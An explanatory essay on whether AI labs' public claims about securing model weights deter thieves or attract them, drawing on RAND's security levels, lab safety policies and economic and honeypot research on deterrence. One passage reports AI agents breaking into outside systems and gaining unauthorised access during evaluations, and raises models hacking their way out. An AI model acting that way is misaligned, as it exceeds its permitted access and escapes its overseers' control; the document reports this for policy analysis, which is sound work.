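# Does announcing strong security protect an AI lab or mark it as a target?

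## What do AI labs tell the world about how they guard their models?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have published policies, blog posts or technical reports about how they protect those models from theft. These describe their encryption, their access rules and sometimes the kinds of thief they hope to stop. Such security claims might deter thieves by showing that the job is hard, or attract them by suggesting that the model is valuable. Burglar alarms and bank vaults raise the same question, but it is harder to answer for AI labs because a model fits in a set of files, some of the people who might want it work for governments, and the labs often announce publicly when a model has become more dangerous.

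### What a thief would take

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its job well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on them because they hold the combined product of the chips, data and research that go into training. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it. They also avoid the lab's monitoring and bans, because those controls run on the lab's own servers.

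RAND lists two things a thief still needs to run a stolen model. One is computing power, which it put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The other is the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. Many employees know this small piece of information, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights. A thief would presumably also want engineers, whom RAND does not list, since a model that fills terabytes has to run across many chips at once. A government or a large company already has all of this. A lone hacker may not, but can still sell the files or post them online, and nobody can recall a file once strangers have downloaded it. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

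A thief who steals a model's weights has the model as it stood on the day of the theft, but does not automatically know how to build its successor. RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, deals with that know-how, which sits partly in code and documents and partly in people's heads, and which can escape in a brief conversation. None of this applies to models whose weights the developer gives away, since guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another.

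### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses terms from RAND's 2024 report. RAND sorted attacks into five classes by "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5), roughly the money, skill and infrastructure behind them. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracked passwords to bribery and armed break-in, and asked experts how feasible each would be for each class. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker, and put each countermeasure at the lowest level where the attack it blocks becomes realistic. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has all the countermeasures from SL1 and SL2.

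| Level | Attacks it should stop | Examples of the attackers | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyists; better hackers who spray attacks at everyone | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs | Weights on servers only, mandatory outside reviews |
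| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber institutions (OC4) | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can run over 100 times a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
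| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best institutions (OC5) | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND says that a system at any of the first four levels "can likely" thwart its attackers, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so, and it judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but much less on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everybody, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also declined to present the levels as a complete standard or a compliance regime. A lab that claims a level without an outside assessor is therefore grading its own work against a rubric on which the experts disagree, especially about the levels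 that matter against states.

At SL4, RAND also wants the organisation to designate which details of its weight security are sensitive, presumably so that it can control who learns them. A lab that moves up the security levels therefore has more achievements to publicise but can safely describe less about them.

Even so, the levels have caught on. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker assumes that most of the audience has read the RAND report. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the top level into requirements for AI data centres. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, a co-author of the RAND report, proposes a national programme to reach that level. Anthropic uses RAND's SL4 as a yardstick for the whole industry, though not as a commitment of its own.

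### Four kinds of security claim

A lab can announce that it has reached some level of security, list its measures, admit which attackers it does not expect to stop, or boast that nobody will get in. Most announcements combine two or three of these, and each gives an attacker something different to use.

The best-known claim to have reached a level came on May 22, 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. AI Safety Levels are Anthropic's own scale, separate from RAND's. The company's earlier models had run under ASL-2, which includes defences against opportunistic attempts to steal the weights. ASL-3 security is meant to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. Those attackers resemble RAND's OC3 class, but the match is loose because OC3 includes insiders, and Anthropic said it still had to work on the more sophisticated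 insider threats.

When Anthropic announced ASL-3 protection for Claude Opus 4, it had been unable to rule out that the model needed it, but had not concluded that it did. The company said it might relax the measures if later tests showed the model to be less dangerous than feared, and that it had ruled out the need for anything stronger. The full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), adds that Anthropic had begun preparing when its best model did not need the standard, because it expected that models in the near future might.

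Anthropic also listed more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and a restriction of employees' machines to approved software. It gave most attention to a limit on outbound traffic. Because weights are so big, a low limit makes them slow to steal, which gives defenders time to notice. If a model fills two terabytes, a thief who is already inside needs a little over two days to get it out at ten megabytes per second, but more than seven months at a hundred kilobytes per second. (These figures are only an illustration, as Anthropic did not publish its limits.) Anthropic called its version preliminary and hoped to reach limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network could hardly finish before somebody noticed. RAND's experts had argued heatedly about a similar idea, rate limits on the systems that have access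 to the weights. Some thought it enormously useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

The lists of safeguards that labs publish grew longer in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test, and Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post of August 31, is mostly about those incidents, but one part describes a company-wide effort to strengthen security that began in early April. Anthropic cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, made internal services verify each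 other's identity, and retired old infrastructure. Roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and the product teams temporarily stopped building most new features.

One reason Anthropic gave was that its model Mythos was "capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers". Companies rarely write this about their own products. The post also describes two dangers besides the familiar one of stolen weights: the company's own models might hack their way out, and someone outside the company might use AI models to attack its systems.

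OpenAI's statements from the same summer concern GPT-6 Astra, then its most advanced model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on August 7, lists isolated test environments, restricted network access, "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", and more monitoring. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on August 18, gives more engineering detail. It describes stronger sandboxes for model-written code, network controls designed so that one compromised component does not give access to the internet or other internal networks, fewer standing privileges, and automated tests in which OpenAI's own models continually probe the boundaries. OpenAI acknowledged that a significant number of workloads were still on hold until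 engineers could move them to the safer set-up.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, no longer discusses theft of the model's weights. It describes safeguards against two routes to severe harm, criminals who misuse the model and a model that acts without authorisation. Someone who stole the weights would bypass a good part of those safeguards. OpenAI returned to the subject two days later with one sentence in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the release. The company said it had increased the security of Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of the weights, with encryption and tighter access controls.

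None of OpenAI's three posts mentions a security level or the kind of thief the protections should stop. A reader learns that OpenAI encrypts the weights, but not whether the company thinks this would stop a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service, or neither. Anthropic's 2025 announcement is more informative. Anthropic writes there that its protections are aimed at "sophisticated non-state attackers", which implies that it does not promise to stop states.

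Anthropic went further in the current version of its main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since July 8. It has a table with one column for what Anthropic plans to do and another for what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. The gap between the columns is wide in places. For a model that could stand in for scarce expert knowledge in designing new biological weapons, the industry column recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", while Anthropic plans protection at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could automate AI research, the industry column again mentions SL4, while Anthropic plans "moonshot" research projects towards security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It reported on April 2, 2026 that it had launched those projects. Anthropic explains the gap as a collective-action problem, since a lab that holds back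 alone may fall behind less careful ones, and says that it cannot commit to the industry column unilaterally. Even where it expects to meet the recommended standard, it says it "cannot make guarantees" against attackers who keep adapting.

AI labs do not seem to claim that their security is unbeatable, as the database company Oracle did in 2001 when it advertised its software as "Unbreakable". None of the announcements above comes close to that. Such a claim would also be hard to defend under the RAND scale, because even its highest level only requires stopping most of the attacks in question.

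But attackers may not read a lab's original announcement. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, covered the ASL-3 launch for the website TechRepublic. The article's summary line described the new protections as preventing "anyone" from stealing the entire weights, which Anthropic had not claimed. Weight encryption was one item in a long list in OpenAI's post of August 7, but the technology news site SiliconANGLE reported that the company was placing particular emphasis on it. Press coverage can turn a careful claim into something closer to a boast, and the lab has little control over that.

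### Why news of security is often news of capability

Labs usually tighten security according to their own policies. These contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the lab must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and says the policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt somewhat similar ones. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists eleven companies whose policies contain provisions on weight security. Nine of those companies' policies also contain capability thresholds.

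Google DeepMind's version explains the mechanism most fully. In February 2025, the company added recommended security levels to its framework to show where it most needed to prevent theft (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026; version 3.1, April 17) defines "Critical Capability Levels" as points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless somebody takes precautions. They cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and the automation of AI research. The company tests its models for early signs that they are approaching these levels. If a model reaches one, the company may treat the remaining risk as acceptable only after assessing the security of the model's weights.

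Under this rule, the weights can pass if their protection reaches the recommended security level, but they can also pass if Google DeepMind judges the protection adequate on other grounds. For example, it may match or exceed what other developers apply to similar models, or the benefits of releasing the weights openly may outweigh the risks. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* praises a stricter "Security Level 2+" standard in the new version but complains that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with little outside accountability. That seems fair. The framework tells outsiders that if a model has certain capabilities, Google DeepMind will protect it in certain ways, but it leaves the company a good deal of discretion over that protection.

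Under rules of this kind, an announcement of stronger security often also discloses that a model may be dangerous. In a May 2025 post, Anthropic said that it had tightened its security and that it could no longer rule out dangerous abilities in Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's post of August 7, 2026 reported that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity and, a few paragraphs later, described stronger weight protection. OpenAI's policy rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out entirely new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1. Its *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on September 3, covers the Critical rating and the encryption of checkpoints in the same paragraph.

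A security upgrade is decent evidence, but not proof, that a lab thinks its model has become more dangerous or soon will be. It isn't proof because labs sometimes act early. Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution, before it knew whether the model needed it, and Google DeepMind (2025) says that it applies some safety and security measures before a model reaches a threshold. Often the reader doesn't need to infer the lab's view, because the lab states it outright.

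### Who reads the announcements

AI labs write almost all of their public security statements for customers, investors, governments and their own staff, rather than for potential thieves. Customers want to know that a supplier who handles their data takes security seriously. Investors have paid for an asset that fits in a set of files, and they want it protected from theft. Regulators and lawmakers read the statements closely, and some laws now require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The office of US Representative Casar cited Anthropic's August 31 post in a follow-up letter that criticised the company for an incident that had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, including the prevention of model theft, and says it does so partly because many people in different departments have to coordinate to meet them.

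So a lab would have reasons to publish security claims even if no attacker read them. But attackers can read them too, and a claim that reassures a senator may give an intelligence officer a different impression.

There are two opposing predictions about what happens after a lab announces strong security. Deterrence is the prediction that attackers will give up or try less hard, because they now expect an attack to take more resources or succeed less often, while the weights are worth the same. Target painting is the prediction that the announcement will attract attackers, because it reveals or suggests that the weights are worth more than they had thought. Both assume that attackers weigh the value of the weights and the odds of getting them against the resources an attack would take. They differ on which of these the announcement changes most, and so on whether the lab should expect fewer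 attacks or more.

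## When does visible protection make an attacker give up?

A thief who is after money will attack when the chance of success, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the cost of trying. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005), a paper about defending a country against terrorists, uses this rule to work out when an attacker stays away altogether. In an invented example, a gang could sell a lab's weights for $10 million, thinks it has a 5% chance of stealing them, and would have to spend $300,000 on the attempt. The attempt would bring in $500,000 on average, so the gang goes ahead. If the lab's protection cuts that chance to 2%, the average falls to $200,000, which is less than the attempt costs, and the gang gives up.

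A gang decides whether to attack based on its own estimate of the chance of success. Protection that outsiders can't see will still stop some break-ins, but it will discourage attempts only by adding to a general impression that AI labs are hard to rob. The gang may also consider losses beyond what it spends on tools and wages. Bier includes retaliation, withdrawn foreign aid and whatever else the attacker could have done instead. So a lab could discourage a thief by showing that a theft would probably fail, or by making even a successful theft look expensive or harmful to the thief. Most security claims are about the chance that a theft would fail.

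Attackers can also try more than once. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, model an attacker who can make any number of attempts. Each attempt costs c and has the same chance s of breaching the system, so the chance that at least one of y attempts works is 1 − (1 − s)^y. If a breach is worth G, the attacker picks the y that maximizes G × [1 − (1 − s)^y] − cy. The attacker gives up once s falls to 1 − e^(−c/G), which is very close to c/G when G is much larger than c. If a breach is worth ten times the cost of an attempt, the attacker gives up when each attempt has less than about a 9.5% chance of working. If it is worth a thousand times the cost, that threshold drops to about 0.1%. Ebel and Mitra call the security spending needed to reach the threshold the "Price of Deterrence".

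Until protection is strong enough to deter an attacker, adding more can bring more attacks. In one of the paper's examples, the prize is worth ten times what an attempt costs, and each attempt has a 75% chance of success if the defender does nothing. By the paper's formulas, the attacker then makes about 1.9 attempts (the model allows fractions). As the defender spends more, this rises to a peak of 3.7 before falling to zero. The defender is better off throughout, because the chance of a breach drops from 93% to 63% at the peak and then to zero. In this example, the defender should spend the full 6.9 units that deterrence requires, to avoid a loss of 10. But the number of attacks is a poor test of whether deterrence is working, because a defender who spent only about a third of that amount would see nearly twice as many attacks as before and might wrongly conclude that its security had attracted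 them.

Treating every attempt as equally likely to succeed is a simplification. A lab that catches a failed break-in will usually fix the hole, so later attempts should be harder than the first.

### A contest over a prize of known value

The economists Baumann, Denter and Friehe ask whether an owner should show or hide precautions against theft. In the simpler version of their model, both sides know what the prize is worth. (The version where only the owner knows gives a rather different answer.) The owner puts effort d into protection, the thief puts effort a into the theft, and the owner keeps the prize with probability d/(d + a), so equal efforts give even odds. The prize is worth J to the owner and (1 − ρ)J to the thief, where ρ is a discount, since stolen goods are usually worth less to the thief. Neither side recovers its effort, whatever the outcome, so the owner expects to net J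 × d/(d + a) − d and the thief expects to net (1 − ρ)J × a/(d + a) − a.

Let the thief's valuation be V = (1 − ρ)J. A thief who can see the protection d adds effort until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs, which happens at a = √(Vd) − d. This effort rises with d until d reaches V/4, then falls to zero at d = V.

Showing protection can therefore help the owner. A hidden extra guard improves the owner's odds, but the thief has to guess the level of protection, d, so the guard doesn't change how hard the thief tries. A visible guard also changes the thief's effort, so the owner in effect moves first and can choose d with the thief's reaction in mind.

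If J = 100 and ρ = 0.2, the thief values the prize at 80. With hidden protection, the owner spends 24.7 and the thief 19.8. The owner keeps the prize 55.6% of the time and nets 30.9 on average. With visible protection, the owner spends 31.25, the thief cuts back to 18.75, and the owner keeps the prize 62.5% of the time and nets 31.25. Showing the protection raises the owner's net by only about 1%, because the extra spending offsets nearly all of the benefit from better odds. The effect on the thief is larger, with the expected net falling from 15.8 to 11.25.

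This thief doesn't give up, though. Deterring the thief would take a visible effort of 80 and leave the owner a net of 20, which is worse than living with the risk. According to the formulas, full deterrence is the owner's best choice only if the thief values the prize at half of what the owner does, or less. The table shows one such case, the case above, and one where the thief values the prize more than the owner does. That last case (ρ = −0.5) applies the formulas outside the range that Baumann, Denter and Friehe consider.

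| Value to the thief (owner: 100) | Protection | Owner's effort | Thief's effort | Owner keeps the prize | Owner's net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Hidden | 20.4 | 8.2 | 71.4% | 51.0 |
| 40 | Shown | 40 | 0 | 100% | 60 |
| 80 | Hidden | 24.7 | 19.8 | 55.6% | 30.9 |
| 80 | Shown | 31.25 | 18.75 | 62.5% | 31.25 |
| 150 | Hidden | 24 | 36 | 40% | 16 |
| 150 | Shown | 16.7 | 33.3 | 33.3% | 16.7 |

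When the thief values the prize more than the owner does, an owner who moves first shows less effort, 16.7 rather than 24. At these values, heavier protection would only make the thief try harder, so the owner does better to spend less and accept a higher risk of theft.

Model weights could easily fall into this case. Unlike the owner of a stolen car, a lab whose model is copied still has it, and loses only exclusive use and some reputation. A government that could not otherwise build such a model might value the copy more than the lab values exclusivity. The lab's calculation would also leave out any harm the thief did to other people with the model. In the last two rows of the table, showing protection makes the owner slightly richer but raises the chance of theft from 60% to 67%, so everyone else would presumably prefer that the protection stay hidden.

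The thief in this contest can also put in a tiny effort at a tiny cost, which is why it is so hard to scare off. Real operations against a well-run company have start-up costs, such as recruiting an insider or finding a flaw that nobody has patched. Suppose the thief in the middle case had to pay 12 before even starting. Against hidden protection the attack still pays, because the thief expects to net 15.8 before the start-up cost. Against visible protection of just over 30, it no longer does. The thief stays at home, and the owner nets about 70 instead of 30.9. (This is an extension of the model, with a start-up cost picked to make the point.)

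Showing protection helps a great deal against an attacker who is almost indifferent about trying, but very little against one who will attack anyway. This seems to be the most useful lesson of the contest model. An announcement's value therefore depends heavily on how many of a lab's potential thieves are close to indifferent.

### Publishing where the guards are

Bier reaches a stronger conclusion about openness in a model developed with the economists Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson. In the model, a defender prefers to make public how it divides its resources among several targets. The attacker picks one target after the defender has divided its resources. The attacker knows how much it values each target, but the defender can only guess.

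A defender can publish how it divides its security spending among targets and do no worse than if it had kept the same division secret. Often it can do better, because an attacker who sees that the most valuable targets are well guarded may turn to something less damaging. If attacks take substantial resources, the attacker may also give up. The exception is a defender that has spent its money badly, because publishing would lead attackers to the valuable targets it left unguarded.

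The result depends on three assumptions. First, the attacker knows exactly how likely an attack on each target is to succeed. Second, any extra spending, however small, increases protection, and the first dollar increases it the most. Third, the attacker values a target the same however well it is guarded.

Bier accepts that secrecy can help when these assumptions don't hold. Air marshals are the best example. An airline can't divide its marshals evenly among all flights, so it puts them on some flights and keeps the list secret. Publishing the list would show hijackers which flights to choose, but announcing that one flight in twenty has a marshal would reveal little. Bier also says secrecy may help when attackers don't know where the valuable things are, because they could work it out from what the defender protects. It may also help against hackers who enjoy breaking into well-defended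 systems, because stronger protection attracts them.

An AI lab could announce that it caps outbound traffic without making theft much easier, because the cap covers every route out of a cluster equally. Revealing which accounts the security team watches most closely would be more like revealing which flights have marshals on board, because an attacker could then avoid them. Bier's result supports publishing how strong the protection is, but not the details an attacker would use to pick a route.

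A lab also has several things to protect, including its weights, customers' data and the know-how behind its next model. Bier shows that guarding one target too well can lead an attacker to choose another whose loss would hurt the defender more. A spy who reads that a lab's weights would take months to copy might recruit a researcher instead. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice, but it is a reason for a lab not to boast about how well it protects its weights while its staff are easy to approach.

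When an attacker's costs are low, raising them makes protection more valuable, because a little more protection would then put some attackers off. Once the costs are high, hardly anyone attacks and the defender can spend less. In Bier's reading, spending on defence rose after the attacks of September 11, 2001 because they revealed that al-Qaeda's costs were lower than Americans had believed. Countries spend little on defence against their allies because an ally's costs of attacking would be high.

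### Spending a lot and still falling short

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI systems. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other sees that commitment before choosing, as in the contest with visible protection. Here the defender invests in finding flaws in a deployed AI system before attackers do, and in repairing the damage quickly when attackers get there first. The attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw. A typical flaw might let a malicious instruction hidden in a document take over an assistant that reads the document.

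The attacker gives up when the defender's rate of finding flaws, multiplied by its rate of repairing them, reaches vr/c. Here v is what the attacker gains per unit of time a flaw stays usable, r is how productive the attacker's search is, and c is the cost of each unit of search. A high rate of finding or repairing flaws can make up for a low rate of the other, because the attacker gains little from finding a flaw that the defender will fix within an hour.

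In the paper's main example, the threshold is 4 and the defender starts with both rates at 1, which lets the attacker succeed half the time. Suppose raising the finding rate by one unit costs the defender 1.5 and raising the repair rate by one unit costs 2. The defender does best by spending on both, but the attacker still has a one-in-three chance of success because the product of the two rates is only about 1.8.

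The defender could deter the attacker completely, but a smaller investment would leave it better off. The paper's formulas imply that reaching the deterrence threshold costs at least about 3.4. The best plan costs 1.4 in investment and leaves an expected loss of 1.6, about 3.0 in total, compared with an expected loss of 4 from doing nothing. So a defender can invest sensibly in every kind of protection it has and still not deter anyone. An outsider who saw only the list of investments could not tell whether they had crossed the threshold.

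The result also depends on the attacker's costs. In another of their experiments, with cheaper defences, the best plan deters the attacker completely when a unit of search costs 0.6, but leaves a 58% chance of compromise when it costs 0.25. If AI tools make hacking cheaper, as many people expect, labs may lose deterrence even if they haven't weakened their security.

Majumdar and Chavan did not calibrate these numbers to real attacks or set out to model the theft of weights. The model's treatment of repair applies poorly to theft, because nobody can repair a theft once the thief has the files. The nearest equivalent is that stolen weights go out of date. If they stay useful to the thief ten times as long as an ordinary flaw would, the lab has to be ten times as good at prevention to deter the same attacker. Replacing its best model every few months gives a lab some help, but a thief who wants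 a capability that is already dangerous enough, such as help with a biological weapon, may not care that a better model has come out.

### Do people behave like this?

All of these models give the attacker an accurate view of the protection, but an attacker may or may not believe a lab's announcement. *On the Disclosure of Defensive Posture* (Hunt, Guney and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react to such statements in a two-target experiment with 975 participants. *New study provides insights for counterterrorism management* (Richter, 2025) describes the set-up. Each participant played a pirate who wanted to steal treasure from two beaches on an island defended by a queen. In each round, the pirate read an official statement from the queen about where she had placed security, knowing that it might be false. The pirate then reported where the defences probably were and chose to attack one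 beach or neither. Participants had incentives to take their choices seriously.

The statements partly worked. They changed what participants believed, and participants were more likely to attack a beach they thought was unprotected. Those who believed both beaches were protected chose more often not to attack at all, even when that belief came from a false statement. This is the kind of deterrence that matters to a lab, because an announcement led participants to decide against attacking before any attack took place.

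But participants also reasoned about the queen's motives. When they knew that she valued one beach much more than the other, they believed more strongly that she had guarded it, even if she announced that only the other had extra security. Most people would presumably reason the same way about an AI lab. Everyone knows that the weights are among its most valuable assets, so a thief will expect them to be protected whether or not the lab says so. Announcing that the weights are guarded therefore probably changes few minds, though an announcement might do more if it persuaded thieves that the protection was better than they had assumed.

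This game is very different from a theft by a skilled intruder. The pirates could not scout the beaches before choosing, whereas a professional intruder can spend months probing a company's network and talking to its former employees. The pirates could also stay at home without answering to a superior who wanted the treasure. The experiment is decent evidence that people take an uncertain security statement into account when they have little other information. That is often the case for hobbyists and opportunists, but much less often for intelligence agencies.

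### What intruders do when they see a warning

Other experiments observed real intruders. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two randomised trials using honeypots, which are computers set up only to be attacked. One trial had 86 computers and 1,058 break-ins, and the other had 502 computers and 3,768 break-ins. Some of the computers showed intruders a warning that certain activity was illegal and that they could be prosecuted.

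The warning significantly shortened intruders' visits, but it did not make them leave at once or reduce how often they came back. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, meaning that the offender still commits the crime but holds back in some way to lower the risk. On repeat visits, the effect was weaker on computers with a fast internet connection. A plausible reason is that a fast connection is worth more to an intruder who wants to use the machine for something else, so the larger gain outweighs the same threat.

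The banner is a weak test of whether security claims deter attackers, for two reasons. Intruders saw it only after they had broken in, so it could not have deterred them from trying. It also threatened punishment, which makes an attack riskier for the intruder, but gave no information about whether the attack would succeed. A threat of prosecution in another country may do little to deter a thief sent by their own government.

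Maimon's slides, *Evidence Based Cyber Security*, describe two later trials that come closer to visible protection. One used 300 internet addresses over six months and varied who appeared to be logged in when the intruder arrived. The slides report the mean number of break-ins on each of 251 computers:

| Who appears to be logged in | Mean break-ins per computer |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 18.5 |
| One ordinary user | 23.8 |
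| Ten ordinary users | 26.7 |
| One administrator | 4.3 |
| Nine ordinary users and an administrator | 4.4 |

Intruders came back less than a quarter as often when an administrator seemed to be present, while the presence of many ordinary users had no such effect. If the result holds up, a sign that somebody competent is watching deters intruders far more than a legal warning does. However, the slides give averages without margins of error, so a few heavily attacked machines could account for part of the difference.

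The other trial tested whether telling intruders about surveillance changes how they behave. It used 190 computers, which displayed a surveillance banner, ran visible monitoring software, did both or did neither. Maimon found that intruders had tried to cover their tracks, for instance by deleting files or the record of their commands, on 57% of the computers with neither measure and 78% of those with both. He found no significant difference between computers with and without a banner. If the first result is real, some intruders who learn that they might be watched stay and take more trouble to hide. A lab that advertises its monitoring may get fewer casual intruders but find the remaining ones harder to spot.

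Other honeypot trials by the same researchers study what happens after a break-in. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, examined whether a surveillance message affects the commands that intruders enter. Testa et al., in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, looked at whether a threat of punishment affects how intruders explore a system and tamper with its files. That trial also compared intruders who had administrator privileges with those who had an ordinary user's, according to *Ruminations on Warning Banners, Deterrence, and System Intrusion Research* (2017). These questions are useful to a security team, but intruders see the message only after they have decided to attack.

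The attackers in these trials were also very different from the thieves AI labs worry about most. They found the honeypots by scanning the internet for open machines and got in with password-guessing software. In RAND's terms, they look like OC1 or OC2 attackers, who take whatever is easy. Nobody had sent them after a particular computer, and the honeypots held nothing they couldn't have found elsewhere. If a warning doesn't stop people with so little at stake from coming back, a similar one seems unlikely to stop a team that wants a particular lab's weights.

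The Tularosa study used professional security testers, only some of whom knew that the network they attacked contained decoys. That makes it a better guide than the honeypots to how experts work when they know a defender may be misleading them. But the participants were there to attack that network, so they could slow down or waste time on the wrong machine, but could not decide that the target wasn't worth the effort.

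## When does visible protection reveal that the prize is worth taking?

A thief who can't see what a target holds has to guess from clues, including how well it is protected. On a street where every house looks the same, a camera over one door makes that house harder to burgle, but a passing burglar may also conclude that the owner has something worth protecting. The models of deterrence described so far leave this out because they assume that thieves know what the prize is worth before they see how it is protected.

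Lacroix and Marceau (1995), in *Private Protection against Crime*, studied owners who know the value of their property and thieves who can see only whether an owner has bought protection. In their model, each thief arrives at a random house and then decides whether to break in. Protection can discourage or encourage that thief, but it can't divert the thief to another house. Baumann and Friehe (2013), in *Private Protection Against Crime when Property Value is Private Information*, let thieves choose their targets, so protection can either divert thieves to other houses or attract them. Their model gives a simple condition for which effect is stronger.

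### More thieves but fewer robberies

In this model, each owner either buys visible protection or doesn't. A thief who reaches an unprotected house can expect to take a share s₀ of its contents. At a protected house, the thief can expect a smaller share, sₓ. The share can mean the fraction of the goods taken, if some are in a vault, or the chance that the burglary succeeds.

Protection costs every owner the same but saves more for owners with more to lose, so only those whose belongings are worth more than a certain amount buy it. A thief who understands this can't tell what any one house contains, but can work out the average value in unprotected houses, E₀, and the higher average in protected ones, Eₓ.

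Thieves then choose which kind of house to look for, and they get in each other's way. With n thieves per house in a group, each thief's chance of finding a suitable target is n^(−α), where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much crowding hurts. The expected haul is this chance multiplied by the share and by the average value. If protected houses offered a bigger haul, thieves would move over to them until crowding cancelled the advantage. They stop moving when

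nₓ^(−α) × sₓEₓ = n₀^(−α) × s₀E₀

which rearranges to

nₓ/n₀ = (sₓEₓ / s₀E₀)^(1/α)

A protected house draws more thieves than an unprotected one whenever a thief's chance of success multiplied by the value he expects to find is higher for the protected house (sₓEₓ > s₀E₀). For example, protection that halves a thief's chance of success still attracts thieves if it leads them to expect contents worth three times as much.

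Suppose the houses in a town hold goods worth anything from 0 to 60, spread evenly, and every owner with more than 20 buys an alarm. The average value is then 10 in houses without alarms and 40 in houses with them. A burglary succeeds half the time without an alarm and a fifth of the time with one, so s₀E₀ is 5 and sₓEₓ is 8. The ratio of sₓEₓ to s₀E₀ is 1.6. With α at 0.5, raising that ratio to the power 1/α gives 1.6², or 2.56. The table sets the number of thieves at one per unprotected house to keep the arithmetic simple.

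| Average per house | No alarm | Alarm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the goods | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Thieves looking for such a house | 1 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Thieves who find it and try | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Successful burglaries | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Value lost | 5 | 12.8 | 2.56 |

Houses with alarms draw 2.56 times as many thieves but are robbed only 0.64 times as often. They still lose more in value, because each successful burglary takes four times as much. An owner deciding whether to buy an alarm would compare the same house with and without one. An owner with goods worth 40 and no alarm would lose 20 on average, so the alarm prevents a loss of 7.2 even though it attracts thieves. The example is consistent if an alarm costs 3.6, because it is then worth buying for all owners with goods worth more than 20, and only for them. More attempts don't necessarily mean more losses, so a lab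 that saw more attempts after a security upgrade shouldn't conclude that the upgrade was a mistake.

The lab might still conclude that announcing the upgrade was a mistake. If the same owner, with goods worth 40, had an alarm that worked just as well but couldn't be seen from the street, thieves would take the house for an ordinary one. Only one would try, with a one-in-five chance of success, and the average loss would be 8 rather than 12.8. This example slightly extends the model, and it holds only while few owners hide their alarms, since thieves would otherwise learn to expect them. Like the owner, a lab decides separately whether to harden its systems and whether to announce it.

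If thieves know what every house contains, visible protection no longer attracts them. Two houses known to hold the same goods differ only in how hard they are to rob, so the ratio of thieves at the protected house to thieves at the unprotected one is (sₓ/s₀)^(1/α), which is always below 1. With the numbers above, it is 0.16. Protection then sends thieves to other houses, and an owner who hid the alarm would lose that benefit.

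Better protection can also remove the attraction. If thieves still inferred a value of 10 for unprotected houses and 40 for protected ones, an alarm that cut their chance of success below 12.5% would make protected houses the less popular targets. An alarm that leaves them a 20% chance makes theft much harder, but not by enough to outweigh the higher value they infer from it.

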